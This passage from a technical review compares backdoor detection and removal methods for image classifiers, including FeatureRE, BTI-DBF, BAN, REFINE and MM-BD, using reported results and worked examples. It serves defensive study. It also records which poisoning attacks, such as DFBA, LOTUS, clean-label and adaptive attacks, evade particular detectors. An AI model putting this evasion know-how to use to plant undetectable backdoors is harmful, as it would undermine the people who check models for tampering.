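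| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | not tested | 1 |

The older detectors did about as well as the new ones on patch triggers, so the advantage of searching in feature space comes almost entirely from the other triggers. The FeatureRE and UNICORN papers name different photo filters, so a difference of two networks in that column means little. Each detector has the same number of false alarms for every attack, which suggests that the researchers reused one set of 20 clean networks. A detector with one false alarm in 20 could have a true false-alarm rate well above 5%.

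FeatureRE also detected nine of ten WaNet networks trained on handwritten digits and eight of ten trained on German traffic signs. Its overall average accuracy was 93%. Across eight attacks and nine architectures, the triggers UNICORN recovered succeeded on 95.6% of pictures on average, though its search took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse's. The patch and filter attacks altered 5% of the training data, whereas 0.15% had been enough for BadNets.

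FeatureRE had more difficulty with clean-label attacks, detecting eight of ten. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, the researchers suspect that these attacks mix trigger features closely with benign ones. If they are right, the assumption that the trigger has its own direction can fail even when the backdoor works, since the attack still succeeded on 86.94% of triggered pictures.

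### Recovered triggers and real triggers

In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared images that FeatureRE and UNICORN produced for IAD with real triggered images. On a two-dimensional map of the features, the produced images lay far from the real ones. Such maps can distort distances, so they also measured distance in the feature space itself and checked whether each method identified the target class. They trained ten networks with different targets and ran each method five times per network.

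On CIFAR-10 networks with IAD, the results were as follows.

| Method | Feature distance from real triggered pictures | Target class identified |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.09 | 18% |
| FeatureRE | 0.13 | 22% |
| UNICORN | 0.09 | 18% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.03 | 100% |

BTI-DBF, the paper's own method, separates the benign features first. UNICORN came no closer to the real pictures than Neural Cleanse, although Neural Cleanse searches only for a fixed pattern of pixels. Guessing would identify the target 10% of the time.

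The failure to identify the target is stronger evidence of a problem than the distances, which have limited value on their own. UNICORN identified the target every time for BadNets, even though its recovered pictures were 18.34 away from the real ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues also note that a method can achieve a small distance and still miss the target.

These results seem to conflict with FeatureRE's detection of 19 out of 20 IAD networks, but the two tests measure different things. FeatureRE's rule overwrites activations to determine whether the network contains a backdoor, whereas Xu, Huang and colleagues fed the recovered pictures to the network and recorded the most common label. A shortage of clean pictures is unlikely to explain the gap, because they gave every method 5% of the training set, or about 250 pictures per class. But they ran their rivals' methods themselves, so differences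 in the attacks or in implementation may have contributed.

Tests of backdoor removal suggest that FeatureRE identified neurons that the backdoor needed in the IAD networks, even though the pictures it recovered were wrong. FeatureRE removes a backdoor by reversing the sign of the activations under its mask. This reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. So the assumption about feature space may hold for IAD, although the search for a matching change to the picture fails.

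Xu, Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the search for the trigger. FeatureRE and UNICORN have to assume that the trigger's effect takes the form of a mask and a pattern before the target class is known or any triggered image is available. If that form is only roughly right, the optimiser can find another change that satisfies the same conditions.

Searches in feature space can miss simple patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAN* that these searches rely too heavily on backdoor features being clearly distinct from benign ones, and that a patch may change the features only slightly. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, FeatureRE identified the target of BadNets attacks in 82% of runs, and Neural Cleanse identified it in all of them.

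## Separating benign features with a learned mask

Xu, Huang and colleagues identified the target in every IAD run with BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features). The method uses the defender's clean, correctly labelled pictures to find the features the network needs to classify ordinary pictures. It keeps those features and treats the rest as the part that may carry a backdoor, so it doesn't have to guess what form a trigger's effect takes.

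### The mask and the generator

As before, A is the feature extractor, a = A(x) are the features of a picture x, and B is the rest of the network. BTI-DBF learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. FeatureRE's mask marks the trigger's activations, but here a value near 1 marks a benign feature. The defender solves

minimise over m:  ℓ(y, B(m ⊙ a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m) ⊙ a)),

summed over clean pictures with true labels y. The formula rewards a mask whose kept features, m ⊙ a, lead to correct predictions and whose complement, (1 − m) ⊙ a, leads to wrong ones.

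The defender then fixes the mask and trains a generator G, a U-Net that turns clean pictures into triggered ones:

minimise over G:  ‖m ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖,  with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ.

The generator must preserve the benign features and change the others as much as possible, while the limit τ keeps the picture close to the original. Suppose the mask is (1, 1, 1, 0) and a clean dog picture has the features (2, 0, 5, 1). A generated picture with features (2, 0, 5, 9) scores 0 − 8 = −8, and one with features (2, 0, 9, 1) scores 4 − 0 = 4. Training lowers the score, so it pushes the generator to change the last feature.

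Neither formula includes a target class, so BTI-DBF needs only one search, whereas Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE need one per class. The defender then finds the target by running the generated pictures through the network and noting the most common label. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN needed.

The mask contributed much of the accuracy. When Xu, Huang and colleagues set it to zero everywhere, so that the generator changed all features as much as it could, they identified the correct target in 68% of BadNets runs and 22% of IAD runs. With the learned mask, both figures were 100%. The result for IAD also depended on splitting the network at its last convolutional layer. When they split it at any of three earlier layers, they identified the target in at most 32% of runs.

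### Repairing a network and judging it

Xu, Huang and colleagues built BTI-DBF to remove backdoors from networks and triggers from inputs. They set model-level detection aside because it does not repair anything. Their unlearning defence, BTI-DBF (U), fine-tunes the network to give the generated pictures their true labels. Their purification defence, BTI-DBF (P), leaves the network unchanged and trains a second generator to undo the first one's changes. Every incoming picture passes through this purifier before the network classifies it.

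On CIFAR-10, five rounds of inversion and unlearning reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 99.88% to 1.36%, and that of a blended noise pattern from 97.31% to 7.92%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. After one round, the success rates were still 21.54% and 31.79%.

A defender can apply such a repair without first deciding whether the network has a backdoor. If it has none, the generator still produces pictures, and fine-tuning on them may slightly reduce accuracy. Some label is always the most common among the generated pictures, even in a clean network, so its existence is not evidence of a backdoor. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured how often this label matched the target in backdoored networks and did not test clean ones. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, BTI-DBF's developers reply to a conference reviewer who objected that the paper showed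 no detection performance. The code that Xu, Huang and colleagues released has separate programs for inversion, unlearning and purification, but none that decides whether a network has a backdoor.

Later researchers added their own rules for deciding whether a network has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues found that the original BTI-DBF flagged every clean network, so they added a threshold on the share of generated pictures that receive the most common label. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues reported no false alarms in 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks and three false alarms in ten networks trained on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Different decision rules probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. A high false alarm rate is a reason against using BTI-DBF as a detector, but it doesn't show that the method fails at repairing networks, which is what its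 developers designed it to do.

### A mask that keeps everything

Xu, Liu and colleagues also make the more basic objection that nothing in the mask objective limits the size of the mask. If every mask value is 1, the mask keeps all the features, which classify clean pictures well. The complement is then all zeros, from which a network can do little better than guess. With ten classes, assigning equal probability to each gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. The objective rewards this loss as if the complement contained misleading features, although the mask has separated nothing. The generator then has no features left to change, so returning each picture unaltered works best.

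A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A network distinguishes dogs from cats, and the attacker's target is "dog". On a clean picture of a dog, the ordinary features put the dog logit 4 above the cat logit. The neuron that the trigger activates also responds weakly to real dogs and adds 0.5 to that lead. If the correct class leads by z, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). The last column of the table adds a penalty of 0.3 for each of the two features that the mask keeps.

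| Mask | Loss with kept features | Loss with complement | Objective | Objective with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both features | 0.011 | 0.693 | −0.682 | −0.082 |
| Leaves out the trigger neuron | 0.018 | 0.474 | −0.456 | −0.156 |

Without the penalty, the mask that keeps both features has the lower objective, so the defender ends up with no backdoor part. The penalty makes it better to leave out the trigger neuron, which contributes too little to clean predictions to offset the penalty for keeping it. Xu, Liu and colleagues solve this the same way, by adding λ|m| to the objective, where |m| is the sum of the mask values.

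The collapse is not inevitable. Suppose the trigger neuron instead responds weakly to clean cats and pushes them 0.5 towards "dog". For a clean cat whose ordinary features give it a lead of 4, leaving out the neuron gives an objective of −0.956, and keeping everything gives −0.663. The original formula then gives the right split without a penalty. The result depends on whether the trigger neuron helps or harms predictions on clean pictures, since the defender has no others. Xu, Liu and colleagues state in their main argument that the mask will fill with ones, but their appendix allows an exception for extremely strong backdoor features.

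Xu, Liu and colleagues observed this problem in one CIFAR-10 test without a penalty. The mask values added up to 8,189 out of a possible 8,192, and the complement's loss was 2.30, the same as for a uniform guess. Adding the penalty makes the result sensitive to its weight λ. At 0.7 the mask still had a size of 7,898, but at 0.8 it shrank to 597, and the kept features then classified clean pictures worse than the complement did, with a loss of 0.99 against 0.23. Xu, Liu and colleagues use 0.75, which is within the range where the mask size drops sharply.

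Xu, Huang and colleagues do not discuss a mask of all ones in the original BTI-DBF paper or in their replies to reviewers. They present the lack of a limit on the mask as an advantage, because the defender does not have to choose the proportion of benign features in advance. Their results suggest that the mask did not collapse completely in their runs, since the method identified the target of every BadNets network, which it could not have done if the generator had returned images unaltered.

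The reason for the disagreement remains unclear. Stopping the search early might have prevented the collapse, since their algorithm starts the mask at zero and updates it for only 20 rounds with a step size of 0.01. But Xu, Liu and colleagues used the same number of rounds and step size, and their mask still filled up without the penalty.

Mask collapse may also explain why BTI-DBF failed against a later attack. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack whose trigger covers the whole picture. The pictures that BTI-DBF generated for it were spread almost evenly over the classes, so no target stood out. A collapsed mask would produce the same spread if the clean pictures were balanced across classes, because the generator would leave them almost unaltered and the network would classify them correctly. The paper instead suggests that BTI-DBF could not isolate the trigger because the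 trigger overlaps with the picture's content everywhere. That is doubtful, because BTI-DBF separates features rather than pixels, and Xu, Huang and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of another chessboard trigger from 100% to 0%.

### Adding worst-case noise to the weights

BAN (backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise) combines the repaired mask with a test of the network's weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues reason that some neurons in a backdoored network form a shortcut to the target class. They expect disturbing these neurons to send many images to that class, instead of spreading errors over many classes as disturbing ordinary neurons would.

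BAN first multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing small values of δ and ξ to maximise the classification loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, each change is at most 30%, and the search takes 30 steps and uses about 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set.

Noise alone gave results that varied considerably from one search to the next, so BAN also learns a mask with the size penalty. It then discards the features that the mask keeps and classifies each picture from the complement,

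B((1 − m) ⊙ A′(x)),

where A′ is the feature extractor with the noisy weights. If the predictions concentrate on one class, the defender reports a backdoor with that class as its target. For all-to-all attacks, the defender examines the predictions for each class separately.

This test needs the penalty because without it the mask could become all ones. The complement would then be all zeros for every picture, so B would return the same label each time, and even a clean network would appear to have a target class.

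Xu, Liu and colleagues illustrate the test on a small network with four fully connected layers and 5,000 pictures. The clean version put 419 pictures in the suspected class, close to the 500 expected if the predictions were spread evenly over ten classes, while the version with a BadNets backdoor put 3,607 there. This concentration was easy to see even though the mask had barely separated the features in this network, with a loss of 2.03 for the kept features and 2.34 for the complement.

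### Detection results by attack

The main comparison used 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each kind. It included Bpp, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, which people hardly notice. The table shows how many networks each method flagged.

| Method | Clean | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | Bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
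| UNICORN | 6 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with mask penalty | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| BAN | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The original BTI-DBF missed 15 of the 20 BadNets networks and every blended one, although both attacks use simple triggers that Neural Cleanse detects easily. With the mask penalty added, it detected nearly all of the networks it had missed. It then did almost as well as BAN on this architecture, so most of BAN's improvement over the original BTI-DBF came from the penalty rather than the noise.

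The noise seems to matter more in other settings. The repaired BTI-DBF flagged six of 20 clean networks on VGG16 and three of 20 on DenseNet121, while BAN flagged none of the 60 clean networks across all three architectures. On TinyImageNet, the repaired method found six of ten WaNet networks and eight of ten IAD networks, while BAN found all 20. BAN was also faster, taking 56 seconds against BTI-DBF's 77 on CIFAR-10 and about 19 minutes against 97 on the 200 ImageNet classes.

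The comparison with FeatureRE and UNICORN is less reliable. With default settings, FeatureRE did not work even on BadNets, and UNICORN flagged every network, including the clean ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore changed the settings of both, and other choices might have produced different results.

### Prominent backdoor features

Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the missed BadNets networks to backdoor features that are not prominent enough. Prominent features here are ones that a mask can isolate and that lead the network to wrong predictions when it has no other features to use. BTI-DBF assumes that backdoor features are prominent and that the network does not need them to classify clean pictures. BAN assumes the same when it learns its mask, but it also uses evidence from the noisy weights.

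The researchers compared attacks by measuring the loss on clean pictures when the network used only the complement. With the size penalty, this loss was 2.80 for Bpp and 2.34 for WaNet, but only 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for the blended attack. At a loss of 0.26, the complement still classified most clean pictures correctly. The penalty had reduced the BadNets mask to a little over a quarter of its maximum size, and both the part kept by the mask and the complement contained enough benign features to recognise the pictures. So the penalty prevented the mask from keeping everything, but it did not separate the backdoor cleanly.

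The measure is also less decisive for IAD. The complement's loss was 2.25, slightly below the loss of a blank guess, and the mask kept 96% of its maximum size. A nearly empty complement would produce a similar loss whether or not it contained backdoor features. The successful detection of IAD is better evidence that the complement contained something useful.

Prominence also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons. For BadNets, the complement's loss rose from 0.17 at a poisoning rate of 1% to 0.35 at 5%, 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. At 50%, clean accuracy fell to 77.83%, which a customer might notice. An attacker who needs only a few poisoned pictures can therefore keep the network accurate and make the backdoor harder to separate. The detection tests used a rate of 5% for BadNets and the blended attack, many times the rate BadNets needs to succeed on CIFAR-10.

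Attackers can also deliberately make a backdoor less prominent. *A4O* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF struggles with COMBAT, an attack that trains its triggers to produce features resembling clean ones. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons.

### Neurons that serve both purposes

A mask assigns a value to each neuron's activation, so it works best when different neurons encode benign content and the trigger. If one neuron encodes both, keeping it leaves part of the backdoor among the benign features, and discarding it removes information used for clean predictions. A mask value of 0.5 splits the activation in half, but both halves contain the same mixture.

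This can happen even when benign content and the trigger have orthogonal directions in feature space. Suppose a network recognises content from the sum of two neurons' activations, p + q, and the trigger from their difference, p − q. A clean picture has the activations (3, 3), and adding the trigger changes them to (6, 0). The content signal stays at 6, while the trigger signal rises from 0 to 6. Because both signals depend on both neurons, no mask over the individual neurons can separate them, although a mask over the sum and the difference could.

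A reviewer of BTI-DBF made a related objection, that the method should fail when a network is compact or a trigger covers the whole picture. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, the developers answer that they never assumed a complete separation between neurons. They argue that fractional mask values let the method separate features that share neurons and account for interactions between them. Fractional values allow for differences of degree, but they cannot separate two signals in one activation, as the example shows.

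The developers' experiments are more persuasive than their argument. They tested a composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary features, and reduced its success rate from 97.10% to 1.88% by unlearning and to 4.50% by purification. They also designed an attack against their own method, called Adaptive BadNets. The attacker first learns the BTI-DBF mask, then fine-tunes the network so that the supposed backdoor features also classify clean pictures correctly. Unlearning still reduced this attack's success rate from 99.98% to 0.78%, and purification reduced it to 5.32%. The developers suggest that hiding the features is difficult and that repeating the inversion helps. A defender who learns a new mask in each round is also harder to fool than one who uses the mask the attacker prepared for.

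Successful unlearning is weak evidence about the mask, though, because fine-tuning can remove some backdoors without a mask. In the BAN experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures reduced the success rate of IAD from 97.88% to 0.46% and that of WaNet from 99.37% to 1.10%. It hardly affected the blended attack, which still succeeded on 99.99% of pictures. The purification results are stronger evidence about the mask because purification does not change the network.

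Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies to some extent on benign and backdoor features being separate. Xu, Liu and colleagues also note that a fixed mask does not always match the two kinds of feature. Yang and colleagues learn a separate mask for each class.

### REFINE and the limits of inversion

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) question whether a defender can reconstruct triggers accurately enough to use them for cleaning images. When they applied BTI-DBF to two CIFAR-10 networks, it recovered the BadNets patch, but the pattern it found for a blended trigger looked quite different from the real one. A purifier that learns to remove the wrong pattern may leave the real trigger in place.

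They also warn that the optimiser may settle on a "pseudo-trigger" instead of the planted trigger. A pseudo-trigger is a change that fools a network because of its general weakness to small, carefully chosen perturbations. A purifier trained on one may damage the benign content of a picture and hardly affect the backdoor.

*REFINE* reports much worse results for BTI-DBF (P) than the original paper did. The table shows the attack success rate after purification, in per cent. Both papers used subsets of ImageNet, with 100 classes in the original and 50 in *REFINE*.

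| Attack | CIFAR-10, original paper | CIFAR-10, REFINE | ImageNet, original paper | ImageNet, REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23 | 5.60 | 7.90 | 6.17 |
| Blended | 1.00 | 61.52 | 1.41 | 97.67 |
| WaNet | 1.60 | 4.37 | 0.14 | 92.17 |
| Label-consistent | 1.11 | 88.92 | not tested | 73.81 |

The two groups agree about BadNets but disagree sharply about the blended attack. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Yiming Li was a corresponding author of both papers. Differences in the triggers or in training could explain some of the gap, but a user cannot know in advance which settings resemble the attack they face. Xu, Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with the unlearning version, which left the blended attack in their tests with a success rate of 100%.

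Chen, Shao and colleagues propose an alternative, REFINE, that works without reconstructing a trigger. It shuffles the class labels, so that "dog" might stand for "truck", and trains a U-Net to redraw each picture so that the unchanged network gives the shuffled answer. It then translates the answer back. Because the network no longer has to classify the redrawn picture as a dog, the U-Net can alter the picture much more heavily and is more likely to destroy the trigger. REFINE kept attack success rates below 3% in all the main tests. Without the label shuffling, the BadNets attack succeeded on 70.76% of pictures.

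This criticism applies more to cleaning images than to detecting backdoors. A purifier needs a close match to the real trigger, but a detector can succeed with a poor reconstruction if it leads to the backdoor's target class. Pseudo-triggers can still cause false alarms, as natural trojans do. BAN doesn't reconstruct a trigger, but its mask must still separate the backdoor's features from benign ones well enough to reveal the target class. REFINE doesn't need this separation, but a customer can't use it to find out whether the supplier planted a backdoor.

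## MM-BD and the target class's large margin

A defender using MM-BD compares only the classes' maximum margins and suspects a class whose maximum is far above the rest. A class's maximum margin is the largest lead its score can have over the next-highest score on any allowed input. Unlike BTI-DBF and BAN, which have to find a backdoor's features before they can identify its target class, MM-BD doesn't require finding either features or a trigger.

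Wang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, expect the target class to stand out because a trigger varies much less than natural features do. Pictures of birds show different species, at different distances and in different light, but the trigger is the same in every poisoned picture. It also has to outweigh everything else in the picture, as the yellow square did on stop signs. Training on many copies of the trigger should therefore make the network overfit to it, which here means responding to it far more strongly than to any natural feature.

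According to this hypothesis, overfitting widens the margin by raising the target class's logit and suppressing the logits of the other classes. To illustrate the suppression, Wang and colleagues searched for the input with the highest "deer" logit in two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one backdoored with a one-pixel trigger and "deer" as the target class. The search maximised only the deer logit, but the other logits were much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one. This result gives only limited support because it compares one class in two networks.

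### Searching for the largest margin

For each class c, the defender solves

maximise over x:  g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x),  with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The search for x starts from random pixel values, and the result does not have to look like a picture. The search repeatedly changes the values a little in the direction that increases the margin. After each step, it moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit. It stops when the margin changes by less than 0.001% from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues ran this search from 30 random starting points per class and kept the largest margin. A ten-class network therefore needs 300 searches, which give the defender ten margins, one per class. The defender then tests whether the largest is an outlier, using a p-value much like PT-RED's.

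MM-BD needs no clean images because it searches for a single input per class, which can be noise, rather than a change that works on many real images.

Each search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one, so the result is a lower bound on the true maximum margin. This matters little if the searches underestimate the maximum by similar amounts for every class. But if the trigger produces a high maximum that few starting points lead to, all 30 searches could miss it.

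MM-BD maximises the margin directly because the simpler method, maximising one logit and calculating the margin afterwards, is unreliable when classes are similar. In a clean TinyImageNet network, the input with the highest "plunger" logit had a "drumstick" logit almost as high, possibly because the objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" was small. When many classes have small margins for this reason, a class with no similar class looks suspicious even though nobody has attacked the network. Maximising the margin avoids this because the search moves away from inputs that also produce a high logit for another class.

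Yang and colleagues compared the margin with the logit alone in a later variant of MM-BD that also penalises a class's natural features. On CIFAR-10 networks with an input-aware trigger, they identified the target class in 84% of trials using the margin and 66% using the logit. The false alarm rate was 4% for both.

### A linear argument and a toy experiment

Wang and colleagues support the hypothesis with a short calculation for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, g_c(x) = w_c · x. Suppose training has given every example, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least τ. Let x_s be a clean picture from the source class s, and let x_s + v be a copy with an additive trigger v and the label t. The two margins are then

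w_s · x_s − w_t · x_s ≥ τ,

w_t · (x_s + v) − w_s · (x_s + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities removes the picture and leaves

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead of τ and then give the target class a lead of τ. The trigger alone therefore gives the target a lead over the source of at least 2τ, while the guaranteed margin on a training picture is only τ.

This does not prove that the target class has the largest maximum margin, because the calculation compares the target with a single source class, while the maximum margin compares it with the strongest of all the other classes. If a third class responded to v as strongly as the target did, the target's margin on v would be zero. In an all-to-one attack with poisoned pictures from every other class, the same inequality holds against each of them, which rules this case out, but it remains possible in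 a one-to-one attack.

A more basic problem is that 2τ and τ are both lower bounds. If τ is 1, the trigger gives a margin of at least 2 against the source class, but a class with very distinctive features might reach 20 on an ordinary picture. The factor of two is not specific to triggers either. For clean pictures x_c and x_s from any two classes, the same steps give

(w_c − w_s) · (x_c − x_s) ≥ 2τ.

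An additive trigger is distinctive because it changes pixel values only slightly. The chessboard trigger in the MM-BD experiments raises alternate pixels by 3/255, so multiplying it by 85 still gives a valid picture. In a linear classifier, this also multiplies the margin by 85, from at least 2τ to at least 170τ. A small trigger needs large weights, and a search over all permitted inputs can combine those weights with the full range of pixel values. This is a better reason to expect a large margin than the factor of two, although it doesn't show how large the other classes' margins can become. The argument applies only to faint triggers, because a patch that already uses the full range of pixel values cannot be scaled up.

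Wang and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on small networks with three hidden layers, whose inputs were points on a plane. They drew 500 training points for each of three classes, spreading each class over many clusters to imitate the variety of natural features. They then added either 10 or 100 poisoned points with class 3 as the target. The networks classified nearly 91% of clean points correctly. The attack succeeded on 92% of test points with 10 poisoned examples and on 99% with 100.

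Because the inputs had only two dimensions, the researchers could plot each class's margin over the whole plane. Class 3 had an unusually large maximum margin in both networks, and this maximum was more extreme with 100 poisoned points. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a nonlinear network. It cannot show that photographs have the same structure, because the researchers built the data to match their premise, with varied classes and a uniform trigger.

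### Detection results on four datasets

The main experiments used the same CIFAR-10 networks on which Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and the other inversion methods produced uneven results. The table shows the percentage of backdoored networks for which MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class. On CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, the trigger worked on images from every class except the target. Most figures come from 30 networks, but those for chessboard and blended triggers on CIFAR-100 and for BadNets on traffic signs come from ten.

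| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 86.7 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| One pixel | 83.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BadNets patch | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Single-colour patch | 76.7 | 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Blended patch | 86.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On TinyImageNet, MM-BD detected nine of ten networks backdoored with BadNets. It passed all the clean networks trained on TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100, as well as 90% of those trained on traffic signs and 86.7% of those trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it thus flagged four of 30 clean networks, or 13.3%, although the test is meant to allow a false-positive rate of 5%.

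MM-BD's main advantage over the older detectors is consistency. Its lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 76.7%, while Neural Cleanse and PT-RED each missed most of the backdoored networks for some triggers. MM-BD was also the fastest, taking 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 network, compared with 50 for ABS and 308 for Neural Cleanse. On TinyImageNet, it took about eight minutes, while Neural Cleanse took about three hours.

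The chessboard gave the lowest rate in three of the four columns. If deep networks behaved like the linear classifier, this trigger should have been the easiest to detect, because the search could amplify it 85 times. The chessboard attack also used more poisoned pictures than any other attack on CIFAR-10, 2,000 compared with 500 for BadNets. The linear argument is therefore a poor guide to which triggers produce the largest margins in practice.

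Wang and colleagues describe MM-BD as effective for any number of source classes, but it did worse with one source class than with nine on all five triggers. Yang and colleagues later found a larger difference. With 5% of the data poisoned, MM-BD identified the target in 90% of trials on all-to-one WaNet attacks and in none on one-to-one WaNet attacks. For BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it identified the target in 82% and 66% of trials, respectively. This may be because a one-to-one trigger only has to override the features of one class, so training suppresses the other logits less. The gap in the linear argument is consistent with this explanation.

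### Other triggers and other kinds of data

WaNet and IAD are harder tests of the claim that MM-BD works whatever the trigger looks like, because neither attack uses one fixed pattern of pixels. MM-BD does not search for such a pattern. With 10% of the training data poisoned, it detected all ten CIFAR-10 networks with a WaNet backdoor and eight of the ten with an IAD backdoor.

Wang and colleagues also tested the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues at four poisoning rates, which must again be shares of the target class.

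| Share of target class poisoned | Pictures altered | Attack success rate | Networks detected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | 11.27% | 1 |
| 1.5% | 75 | 65.13% | 6 |
| 6% | 300 | 88.26% | 8 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 94.13% | 10 |

Missing the attack at the lowest rate does little harm, because the backdoor hardly worked. At 1.5%, however, the trigger succeeded on about two-thirds of pictures, and MM-BD still missed four of the ten networks. These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' description of the maximum margin as a sign of attacks with a sufficiently high success rate.

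Another test used five backdoored networks trained with differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence and obscures it with noise. This should reduce overfitting, and the margins of all classes did become much smaller. MM-BD still detected all five networks, which suggests that the target class's margin only has to be large relative to those of the other classes. However, the networks' clean accuracy was 58%, so they were of little practical use.

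MM-BD also works on inputs other than images. In a test on spoken commands, where the trigger replaced 40 of the 8,000 values in each recording, it detected all ten backdoored networks and flagged none of the ten clean ones.

MM-BD performed less well on point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points. The trigger was a small cluster of extra points, meant to imitate an object such as a ball carried by a pedestrian. MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoored networks and flagged two of ten clean ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that natural trojans in point-cloud networks may explain this.

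### What MM-BD still assumes about triggers

Wang and colleagues show that a defender can use MM-BD without knowing how the attacker inserts the trigger, so the same search applies to a patch, a blend or a warp. This is narrower than their claim that MM-BD makes no assumptions about the trigger, because their explanation of why the search should succeed depends on properties of the trigger and of the training.

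First, poisoned pictures must have something in common. IAD seems to violate this condition because it gives every picture its own trigger, but Wang and colleagues argue that these triggers still share features and resemble one another in some internal representation of the network. The requirement then applies to features rather than pixels, and FeatureRE also looks for the common element there. The detection of eight IAD networks is consistent with this argument, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the similarity.

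Wang and colleagues did not test LOTUS, an attack that divides pictures into groups and gives each group a different trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that MM-BD missed all 44 networks with a LOTUS backdoor. They developed a competing detector, so they had less reason to find the best settings for MM-BD, but they used its official code and adjusted its threshold for each dataset and architecture.

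The second condition is that training must overfit to the trigger. An attacker can skip training and write the backdoor directly into a finished network's weights. An attack called DFBA does this in about 11 milliseconds by changing weights along a path from the input to the output. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, MM-BD detected only two of 64 networks with a DFBA backdoor.

On traffic signs, MM-BD detected 77.5% of ResNet-18 networks and 85% of VGG16 networks with patch triggers planted by training. With DFBA, it detected only one of 44 networks of the same two architectures on the same dataset. MM-BD did poorly in much of that study, so the low DFBA figure alone might mean little, but the difference is good evidence that the large margin comes from the training and that a working backdoor does not need one.

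Even when a backdoor is trained into a network with a fixed trigger, the target class can have an ordinary margin. The clean-label attack in *Checkerboard* needed only 20 altered CIFAR-10 pictures to succeed on 95.72% of triggered pictures. The target class's maximum margin was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96, and MM-BD missed the attack, with a p-value of 0.99. It also missed the attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

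This result contradicts the claim that a high success rate is enough to make the margin stand out. The trigger's pattern is unlikely to be why the margin did not stand out, because MM-BD detected most CIFAR-10 networks with a similar chessboard trigger. Those networks had learned the trigger from 2,000 relabelled pictures. With 20 correctly labelled pictures, the trigger appears far less often during training and never has to overcome the features of another class. Either difference could prevent the overfitting, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Yang and colleagues also found that MM-BD often fails at low poisoning rates with ordinary relabelled pictures.

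The third condition is that inputs can change in small steps, as pixel values and sound recordings can, because the search uses gradient ascent. Sentences consist of separate words, and a word like "cat" can't be changed slightly to increase the margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that a genetic algorithm, which tries out combinations and keeps the most successful, could replace gradient ascent for text, but they did not test this.

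An attacker who controls training can also keep the target class's maximum margin small on purpose.

### Large margins without large activations

Wang and colleagues attribute the raised target logit to unusually large activations in some neurons. Their companion method, MM-BM, therefore tries to disable a backdoor by capping activations, without changing the network's weights. The defender gives each neuron an upper limit z, so that an activation h becomes min(h, z), and sets the limits as low as possible while keeping the logits on a small set of clean images almost unchanged.

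With 20 clean pictures per class, capping reduced the success rate of BadNets attacks with nine source classes from 99.9% to 1.8%, and that of the blended patch from 96.9% to 9.9%. It had almost no effect on the chessboard, which still succeeded on 99.5% of pictures. Even with 500 clean pictures per class, the chessboard succeeded on 53.1%. Yet MM-BD had detected 90% of the chessboard networks with nine source classes, so their target classes usually had outsized margins.

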